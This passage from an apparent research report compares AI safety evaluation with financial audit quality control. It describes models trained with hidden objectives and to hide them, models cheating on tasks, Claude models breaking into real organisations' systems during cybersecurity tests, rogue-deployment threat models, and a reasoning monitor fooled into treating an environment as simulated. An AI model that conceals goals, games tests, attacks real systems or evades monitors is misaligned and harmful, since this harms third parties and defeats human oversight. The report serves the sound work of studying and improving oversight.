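| Scoring | Deciding whether a transaction is faulty | Auditors can often compare it with a contract or payment, while many AI responses have no such record |
| Behaviour under test | **None** for the accounts themselves; the nearest is concealment by managers | The model is both the thing under examination and the main source of evidence |
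| Inference from score to risk | Estimating the errors in a whole account from a sample; judging whether a company will survive | Evaluators have to predict behaviour in situations that may be unlike any they tested |

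## How often AI safety evaluators have been found wrong

We can measure how often AI safety evaluators are wrong only when someone knows the right answer independently. In finance, an inspection, a restatement or a bankruptcy can reveal it, but AI evaluation has few equivalents yet. Most of the evidence comes from models in which researchers have deliberately hidden a fault. There is also a short series of outside reviews of one developer's safety reports, and that developer has described incidents it overlooked in its own records.

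### Models with a planted fault

A planted-fault test gives a true miss rate, because whoever planted the faults knows how many there are. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly downloadable model, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, are hard to overlook. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as giving gushing feedback to Anthropic employees while responding normally to everyone else.

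The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. They taught it through either example conversations or invented documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it. Without this second stage, versions trained on documents admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test questions, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The more effective method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%. An automated check confirmed that all 56 versions still showed their behaviour more often than the original model, so an investigator who found nothing had missed a behaviour that was there.

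The investigator was an AI agent that could write instructions for the model and talk to it, and in some set-ups it had extra tools. At the end, it named up to ten behaviours it suspected, and another AI model judged whether any matched the real one. The researchers ran each of 13 tool set-ups 16 times on every model, for a total of more than 11,600 investigations.

Using conversation alone, the agent missed the hidden behaviour about 63% of the time. With either of the two best tools, it missed slightly less than half the time. Both tools used a helper model to generate a wide variety of prompts, then gave the agent all of the target's replies. This is how the agent caught the model that flattered Anthropic's staff. When the tool had the model write messages that a user might send, some introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher, and the replies to those were suspiciously enthusiastic.

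The agent's success rate varied widely around these averages. It found flattery reliably, but in some versions it never found a tendency to argue against AI regulation. This variation limits the gain from repeating an investigation. Three investigations would expose somewhere between 37% of the models, if the agent caught the same ones every time, and 75%, if every model had an independent 37% chance of exposure each time.

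Allowing the agent ten guesses makes the task easier than a real evaluation, in which a developer would have to follow up every suspicion. Every model in the set also has a hidden behaviour, so the test can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model. An agent could improve its score by varying its guesses more, without getting better at telling a bad model from a good one.

### What extra access and better tools added

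AuditBench partly supports the case for giving evaluators white-box access. The best white-box tool was a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal calculations. In one group of model versions, it beat plain conversation on eight of the 14 behaviours, and it raised the success rate for detecting opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. Averaged over all the models, however, white-box tools did worse than the best prompting tools, and they helped mainly with the easier targets. An evaluator who looked only at the averages might drop the one tool that can find a particular fault.

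Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the investigator and checked whether its output had enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the investigator's results. Agents tended to use a good tool five or ten times and then go back to chatting. Some followed false leads, and some saw the hidden behaviour but took it for an ordinary quirk, much as an auditor might pick out a false invoice and not recognise it. Developers who report how well their detection tools work in isolation may therefore be overstating how much their evaluators catch.

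### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a similar test taken by people. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic wrote fake documents describing invented flaws in the automated scoring system that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, and trained a model to exploit those flaws. One was that the scoring system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed the scoring system would reward.

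Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective. The fourth had only an ordinary user's access, without the model's internals or training data, and did not find it.

This is a success rate of 75%, but with four teams the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. The result is consistent with better access reducing misses, but one team's failure could be due to its members rather than its access.

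Anthropic later gave AI agents the same problem. *Automated Auditing* (Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reported that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. The improvement suggests that agents found different clues in different runs. The 13% is not comparable with the 37% in AuditBench because the agents, the target models and the rules for a correct answer all differ.

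### Why natural faults may be easier or harder to find

A miss rate on planted faults applies to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Planted faults are probably easier to find, partly because investigators in these tests have good reason to think that something is there and keep looking. The training that plants a fault can also leave traces. The model that flattered Anthropic's staff produced messages that revealed the habit because it had been trained on conversations with them. A model that developed the same habit by accident might not have produced such revealing messages.

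METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) makes a related objection. Anthropic had cited the hidden-objective exercise and the automated agents as evidence that its audits could catch misalignment. METR was not surprised that auditors could catch behaviours so broad, common and easy to trigger, especially when they could read the training data. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic would catch something much rarer or more sophisticated, and thought the exercises provided little evidence on that.

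On the other hand, AuditBench's models were trained specifically not to confess, which may not be true of a model with a natural fault. Before that training, some versions confessed in response to about half of direct questions. A developer's own evaluators can also search training records and months of real use, while the AuditBench agent had only the model. Planted behaviours are also often arbitrary, so an investigator can't predict them from what usually goes wrong in training.

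The miss rate also depends on how people plant the fault. Models trained on documents were much easier to investigate than models trained on conversations, and one of the two methods for preventing confessions made models much harder to investigate than the other did. These differences held across behaviours and tools. So there is no single miss rate even for one behaviour, and nobody knows which of the four combinations of training data and confession-prevention method most resembles how a real model would go wrong.

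### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The closest thing to an inspection record in AI safety is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In each report, Anthropic's staff argue that some risk from its models is low. METR then says whether it agrees and, separately, whether the evidence is good enough. These reviews inspect the work of Anthropic's internal evaluators, and nobody has inspected METR's reviews in the same way.

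The earliest review, from October 2025, covers the risk that Claude Opus 4, acting on its own, would do something that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of test data, and got written and spoken answers to its questions. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, then tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers, and had completed one interview by the time it published.

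METR agreed with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) that the risk was very low, and thought the evidence strong enough overall to support this. It still had three significant objections, down from six in an earlier draft. According to the report, the internal reviewers also endorsed the conclusion but doubted some of the arguments.

The review caught at least one mistake before publication. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it may teach a model to write reasoning that only looks harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Auditors similarly correct errors in draft accounts, but the public rarely hears about them.

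In March 2026, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again gave METR the unredacted report and a draft internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two major objections to the evidence: Anthropic had not properly examined whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, and had offered very little to show what the model could not do.

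One of the report's four main claims was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. This amounts to saying that the evaluators' miss rate is low, and it is the only one of the four claims about which METR said it was "uncertain". METR knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had not caught, though none of it was severe. For example, while measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. METR had not used identical checks for the two models, so the increase is only suggestive.

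Anthropic also told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to do suspicious work unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments. That response seems right, since a methodological fault could as easily have understated the risk.

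Anthropic then revised its report. METR reviewed the new version and dropped two significant and six minor objections, but kept its verdict, its two major objections and the same uncertainty. METR published both reviews and recommends that readers use its review of the original report. Publishing both gives the public more than it gets in financial auditing, where inspectors' drafts stay confidential.

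In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do this was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The review's most serious complaint is that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so an employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at zero would have given the same answer.

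Five of the 16 participants had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

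METR's March review had made the same mistake, stating that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. The error is small, but it shows how a reviewer who works from an auditee's summary can repeat its errors. The mistake came to light because METR reviewed the same survey again and got more detail.

METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. But it agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the fact that nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research in the months since its release. METR also thought Anthropic was ruling out the wrong thing, because a model that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating research.

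**October 2026.** The misalignment section of the August risk report got the lightest review, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic claimed in that section that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. METR's best guess was that the overall risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

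In November 2026, METR reviewed the same report's section on automated research, with much better access. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

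### Unsupported conclusions and wrong ones

The PCAOB distinguishes an opinion that lacked enough evidence from one that turned out to be wrong. METR does not use these categories, so the last column below is an interpretation of its verdicts.

| Review | What METR had to work with | Verdict on the conclusion | Verdict on the evidence | Nearest audit category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions, one interview | Agreed | Adequate overall, with three significant objections | Supported |
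| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 (two versions) | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed, but uncertain about one of four main claims | Two major objections in both versions | Partly unsupported |
| May 2026, automated research | Non-public supplement, survey questions, material from the March review | Agreed | Inadequate | Unsupported |
| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal report | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment | Unsupported |
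| November 2026, automated research | Private report and extensive other non-public data | Agreed on catastrophe; early warning threshold plausibly crossed | Mostly redacted from the public version | Possibly incorrect on the threshold |

Counting the two March reviews as one, METR found the evidence clearly insufficient in two of five cases, but it did not find the main conclusion wrong in any of them. Anthropic's evaluators therefore resemble financial auditors, whose inspectors often find that the auditor had too little evidence but seldom establish that the opinion was wrong.

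Five reviews are far too few to take that comparison further. If they were a random sample, finding two unsupported conclusions would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%, and finding none wrong with a rate as high as 45%. They aren't a random sample, and they aren't five separate cases, because two of the reviews cover the same model and two others cover parts of the same report.

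A deeper problem with the zero is that errors would be hard to detect. A company can discover that its accounts were wrong and restate them, but there is no such test for a claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely. If Anthropic put the risk at 1% when it was really 5%, the most likely outcome would still be no catastrophe. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the more general point that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Until they do, "METR agreed" means that a second group of well-informed people reached the same judgement, partly based on information from the first group.

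In both March and May, METR also drew confidence from Opus 4.6 having been in public use without a disaster. An evaluator deciding whether to approve a release doesn't have that reassurance. By METR's account of the May review, the evidence in Anthropic's report would probably not have been enough by itself. METR's agreement months later is therefore only weak evidence that the original decision was justified.

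### Who agrees to be reviewed

All of these reviews concern Anthropic, which chose to write the reports and to let METR see unpublished material. Other developers may do better or worse work, but these reviews don't show which. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the March, May and October 2026 reviews. METR reworded one minor objection in March because the original wording revealed too much about how Anthropic had changed its training, but METR says no major conclusion depended on the missing information.

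METR's Frontier Risk Report covers four companies, including Anthropic. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models as of February and March 2026, along with the models' full written reasoning and information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it highly robust against efforts to detect and stop it.

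The companies could not veto this report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined, seen an unfavourable draft and left. METR is unusually frank about the other compromises. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not especially relevant to its main assessment.

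The published record probably understates how many faults METR noticed. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak or marginal claims is reasonable editing. But an evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to judge unflattering claims weak or marginal, and outsiders cannot check those judgments.

In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

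### Incidents that Anthropic's search missed

Anthropic itself reported the best-documented miss by an internal evaluator, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations for anything similar.

In these evaluations, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. In three incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed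 it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them.

Anthropic started this search on a Thursday and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The search was fast but incomplete, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The runs included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

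Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as before. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

The July search therefore missed one of four known incidents, or one of the seven runs involved. It may have missed more, because the wider search might also have missed some. The wider search found all four known incidents again, but this is only modest evidence that it missed no others. A search that caught half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and more often if its designers had those four in mind when they built it. Both searches also relied on AI models to recognise the problem, so they may have missed the same incidents.

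The agent's mistake in July was that it never found the relevant transcripts, so reading the ones it had more carefully would not have helped. Nobody discovered the January incident for about seven months, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the attacks either.

The January incident also weakens one of the reasons METR gave for its March verdict, which was that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That remained true, since the January break-in happened during a test, with an early version of the model and without the usual safeguards. It doesn't show that METR was wrong about the risk of catastrophe. But Anthropic had a record of a serious incident involving a version of the same model, and neither its evaluators nor its reviewers knew. In October 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more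 effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that "we found nothing concerning" would be stronger evidence.

### A diagnosis that changed

Closer study also undermined Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because it thought the models had wrongly believed that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. In September, it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

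To test the explanation, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the model, they were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it carry on with its task.

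The July report had also presented the research model's behaviour as somewhat reassuring, because the model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran that episode, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. The single run had given the wrong impression of how the model usually behaves, and Anthropic discovered this only because it could replay the episode.

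None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had indicated misalignment this severe, although the behaviour was not rare in certain circumstances. In a simulation Anthropic later built to resemble the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Running more of the old tests would probably not have helped, because none of them gave the model both mixed signals about whether the setting was real and a task with no legitimate solution. The 80% figure applies only to that unusual situation, not to everyday use.

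Anthropic missed this problem because nobody had thought to create the situation in which it appeared. AuditBench would not have measured this kind of miss, because its designers chose 14 behaviours they could imagine and confirmed that they could trigger each one.

Anthropic also tested its monitors on the incidents, which made for a small test on natural faults. Its new monitors that can block a model's actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another type checks the model's reasoning afterwards for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It caught the other incidents Anthropic tried but would have missed the one Anthropic found most worrying, which involved Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

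## Which quality controls reduce assurance errors

Anthropic found the January break-in only because it went back to its records after the first search. Most quality controls in other professions also add another review of the work, or give the assessor a stronger reason to do it properly the first time. These controls differ widely in cost and in the strength of the evidence that they work.

### Review by a second partner

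Before an audit firm signs its opinion on a listed company, a partner from outside the audit team reviews the team's main judgements. The review is meant to catch weak reasoning and overconfidence. The reviewer mostly reads the team's file, so the review takes little work but won't catch a false invoice that the team never looked at.

Second reviews are often inadequate themselves. In its 2025 survey, IFIAR reports that regulators found deficient second reviews at 26 firms, or 20% of those where they examined the subject. Of the 27 findings that regulators classified, 20 were about reviews that did not go deep enough and only one was about a late review.

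When regulators looked at individual audits, they found fault with the second review in 10 of 341 (3%). This is the share of audits in which the review was visibly poor, whereas the 20% is the share of firms with a weakness in their review system. Neither figure measures the share of bad audits that reviewers fail to stop.

US rules also require this review, so all 39 deficient audits that inspectors found at the six large US firms in 2025 should have passed one. But outsiders can't tell whether the review stops many bad audits or very few, because they never see the opinions that a reviewer blocked or sent back for more work.

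Firms also inspect some of their own finished audits. In the 2025 survey, regulators reported 21 cases where these internal inspections had missed problems, up from six a year earlier.

### Inspection by a public regulator

Inspection targets auditors who gather too little evidence. Under the US system, companies must pay a fee and auditors must spend time answering inspectors.

Some of the best evidence that inspection changes auditors' behaviour comes from comparing auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Foreign companies listed in the United States need auditors registered with the PCAOB, but for years some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses, and that their clients showed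 fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries that allowed inspections simply had better auditors.

The main objection is that auditors may improve their paperwork more than their ability to find errors. Inspectors read files, so the easiest way to pass is to write a better file. An auditor who adds a memo justifying last year's sample size may avoid a deficiency without finding any more errors. The same doubt applies to the fall in US deficiency rates in 2025.

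Lamoreaux's results partly answer this, because a going-concern warning is the auditor's conclusion, not paperwork. But nervous auditors might also give healthy companies more false warnings. DeFond and Lennox (2017) come closer to testing detection in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* When inspectors criticised a firm's audits of internal controls more often, the firm went on to declare more clients' controls ineffective, including those of clients whose accounts were misstated at the time, as we would expect if detection had improved. The firm's fees rose too, so clients probably paid for the extra work.

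Inspection therefore seems to improve audits themselves as well as the files. These studies don't show how much it lowers the miss rate, because they count the warnings and adverse opinions auditors issued, and nobody knows how many they should have issued.

### Back-checks and re-performance

Random back-checks are meant to catch invented or careless results. They were one part of the reform that cut false reports of compliance by about 80% in Gujarat. If an assessor invents ten readings and checkers repeat a random 20% of all readings, there is an 89% chance that they will repeat at least one invented reading (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The back-checks add roughly a fifth of the original measurement work, plus the checkers' travel.

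Re-performance repeats the whole check. It can cost as much as the original, but it can find problems that the first assessor never looked for, and it produces an estimate of the miss rate.

Measuring miss rates does not reduce them unless someone acts on the results. CMS measured hospital accreditors' disparity rates for years, but the rates did not fall to a level it considered acceptable. The Gujarat back-checks affected auditors' pay, while a hospital accreditor with a high disparity rate could usually continue operating as before.

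Both controls are better suited to AI than to factories, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and let someone else run the same test on it a month later, while a factory's wastewater changes between visits. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, already lists confirming a developer's own evaluations as one use of outside assessment.

### Rotation

Rotation targets familiarity and dependence on one client. New inspectors did find more problems in Florida's restaurants, and slightly more in factories.

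The results are less encouraging in financial auditing, where US rules make the lead partner on an audit step down after five years. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used PCAOB data to study these changes. They found no evidence that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that it improved when a new one took over. This may be because the new partner inherits the old team and its files, and has to learn a business that is far more complicated than a kitchen.

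Changing the whole audit firm would give a fresher look, but it doesn't remove the incentive to please the client, because a client that has to change auditors can pick another lenient one. Gujarat's ordinary auditors already had to rotate, and they still missed most of the readings over the limit.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators who work inside AI companies to reduce familiarity bias and capture. METR's experience is a reason for caution about rotation. It discovered its mistake about Anthropic's staff survey because it came back to the survey two months later. A new evaluator might have asked better questions, but could also have copied the mistake from METR's published review.

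### Joint audits

In a joint audit, two firms audit the same company and both sign the opinion. France requires this for many large companies. A company should find two firms harder to pressure than one, and each firm might notice what the other overlooks.

The second benefit depends on whether the firms repeat each other's work or divide it. Suppose each firm would miss half of the errors in the accounts it checks. If they split the accounts, they still miss half of all errors. If both check everything and their misses are independent, they miss a quarter, but the work costs twice as much. Firms normally divide the work and review each other's conclusions, so most transactions get only one test.

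Denmark required joint audits until 2005. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) found no clear evidence that audit quality fell after the requirement ended. The study measured quality from published accounts and could have missed a small change. Still, if requiring a second auditor had improved quality much, ending the requirement ought to have had a visible effect.

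### Accreditation and proficiency tests

Accreditation bodies check an assessor's qualifications and procedures. This can keep out people who don't know how to do the work, but it does little to stop competent assessors from skipping it. Gujarat's auditors were unreliable despite being certified.

A proficiency test is more informative, because the assessor examines cases whose answers the tester already knows. The results depend heavily on whether the assessor knows it is a test. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) report in *Crisis in Drug Testing* that the US Centers for Disease Control sent 13 laboratories urine samples with known contents, disguised as ordinary patients' samples. Laboratories missed anywhere from none to all of the cocaine samples. They did much better on samples they knew to be tests, apparently because they took more care with them.

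*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends proficiency tests for AI evaluators, with simulated cases hidden in their routine work where feasible. Models with planted faults, like those in AuditBench, could serve as test cases. Testers would also need to include sound models to count false alarms. Hiding the tests would be difficult because evaluators would notice if an unfamiliar model arrived without the usual staff, documents and deadlines. Testers would probably need a developer's help to pass off an altered model as a real release candidate.

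### Liability

Lawsuits increase L in the earlier inequality, the cost of getting caught. In 1995, Congress made it harder for US investors to sue over misleading accounts. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) compared companies that went bankrupt before and after the change, and found that auditors were less likely to have given a going-concern warning afterwards. Other changes in the late 1990s may explain part of the difference, but the result fits the idea that auditors warn more often when failing to warn could cost them more.

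Liability has drawbacks. It encourages assessors to issue warnings just to protect themselves, and an assessor who could lose everything in one lawsuit may refuse the riskiest clients, who most need checking. Liability also works only if someone eventually discovers the error, which will rarely happen when an evaluator underestimates the risk of a catastrophe.

US lawmakers are considering reducing AI evaluators' liability. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a federal discussion draft from June 2026 would make licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would protect honest evaluators from developers angry about an unfavourable report, but it would also prevent people misled by a careless evaluator's report from suing. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower protection that depends on the evaluator following established good practice.

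Connecticut's pilot scheme changes the developer's incentives by letting companies that pass a check use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A clean result can therefore save the developer money, which makes a lenient evaluator more attractive.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations of AI. The Forum is a group of evaluation organisations. One of them, SecureBio, tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, and it describes how it applies the standard:

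- **Access.** It asks for versions of the model without safety training or filters, discloses which versions it received, and reports if the access was inadequate.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It sometimes asks developers to cover its costs, discloses this, and never accepts payment that depends on the results.
- **Control of the analysis.** It chooses the methods and writes its own report. Developers see the report in advance and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings.
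- **Transparency.** It describes the tests, tools and settings, and reports whether any redactions affect the conclusions.

SecureBio also keeps a private set of tasks and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the shared tasks. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen the answers. SecureBio also publishes corrections if it finds errors in its reports.

These rules resemble the independence rules for financial auditors, and they target bias, poor access and selective publication. Unlike the Gujarat reform, they let the developer choose its evaluator, and they don't require the evaluator to show that it can find a known fault. AEF-1's effect on error rates is untested, and a description like SecureBio's is an assessor's claim about itself, which is the kind of claim inspectors are meant to check.

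### What the four AI Assurance Levels can rule out

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels are meant to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several model versions, some non-public documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
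| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of tests; policies that staff do not follow | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; during 2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
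| 4, very high | Continuous; checks of the computing hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods unknown even to well-funded experts | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

The two middle columns are design goals. Nobody has measured how often an audit at any of these levels misses a fault. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the access each level allows and asking them to investigate models with planted faults.

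Some components of the levels have better support than the levels as a whole. At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's tests, which is partial re-performance. At level 3, someone other than the developer must pay the auditors, as in Gujarat. Level 4 uses several audit teams that share no dependencies, which avoids the main weakness of ordinary joint audits.

The scale mostly measures protection against a careless or dishonest company. An honest company can still have a model that misbehaves in a situation nobody thought to test, as happened at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even a level 3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques. "High assurance" therefore does not mean that the model is very probably safe.

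### An inspecting body for AI auditors

Several groups want a body that inspects AI auditors the way the PCAOB inspects financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, though the government would give final approval to its standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would handle both funding and accreditation.

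Kalkar and colleagues describe the inspections in most detail. The inspecting body would review a random sample of evaluations, as well as high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. It would accept each evaluation, accept it with corrections, or declare it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusion lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from taking new work. The body would not carry out evaluations itself, because it would then be inspecting its own work.

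Of the AI proposals, this one most closely resembles a quality control supported by evidence. It would probably make evaluators more careful, but if inspectors only read files, it would also encourage evaluators to improve their paperwork and would produce another deficiency rate. Kalkar and colleagues' plan for a protected reserve could help more. The reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies that fund it nor the original evaluators could veto. With enough money to repeat a random sample of evaluations every year, the body could publish a miss rate.

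As a first step, California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency will approve evaluators that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use an approved evaluator.

### Recording tests in advance, and audit cards

An evaluator who runs many tests can choose afterwards which ones to emphasise. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator record the question, model version, methods and required evidence before testing starts, and explain any later change. The report would separate planned tests from those added later. "Insufficient evidence" would be an acceptable result, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

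Registering a study's main outcome in advance probably reduces selective reporting. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large US government-funded trials of heart treatments published before and after 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcomes. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 later ones. There are other possible explanations, such as that the easy treatments had already been found, but the drop is so large that selective reporting in the earlier trials probably accounts for part of it. Nobody has run the equivalent comparison on AI evaluations.

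Staufer and colleagues propose adding an audit card to each evaluation report, a standard summary of who did the evaluation, what it covered, which methods and access they used, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed it. The card could stop readers from giving three days of prompting the same weight as three months of investigation, though this too is untested. It wouldn't help evaluators find more faults.

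### Objections to the AI proposals

The most obvious objection is that audits may be too slow. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a new model about every two months, while a level 2 audit takes months, so a model could easily be replaced before its audit is finished. Official guidance also lags. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) covers automated tests, but not AI agents or deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards.

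Brundage and colleagues propose matching the audit schedule to what is changing. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review each major release separately, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. A certificate would lapse when the facts behind it changed. Similarly, an Ohio bill would let the state revoke the licence of an evaluator whose methods became obsolete. This approach is sensible, but someone must still decide which changes matter, and AI has no agreed test of materiality.

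Checklists may also displace judgement. Kalkar and colleagues expect commercial pressure to push evaluators towards quick, standardised checks. A checklist would have missed the behaviour behind Anthropic's incidents. The proposed remedy is to standardise the process and the reporting but let auditors choose their methods and follow up surprises. Inspectors would then have to judge whether an unusual choice was a good one, which takes more skill than confirming that a required step was completed.

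The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with the staff of the companies they evaluate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, according to Kalkar and colleagues. People who share the same ideas about risk are likely to share blind spots, so a second evaluator from the same circle adds less assurance than if the two evaluators' errors were independent. Training, specialist subcontractors and tiered qualifications would widen the pool, but slowly, and in the meantime experts who join an inspecting body leave fewer people to do evaluations.

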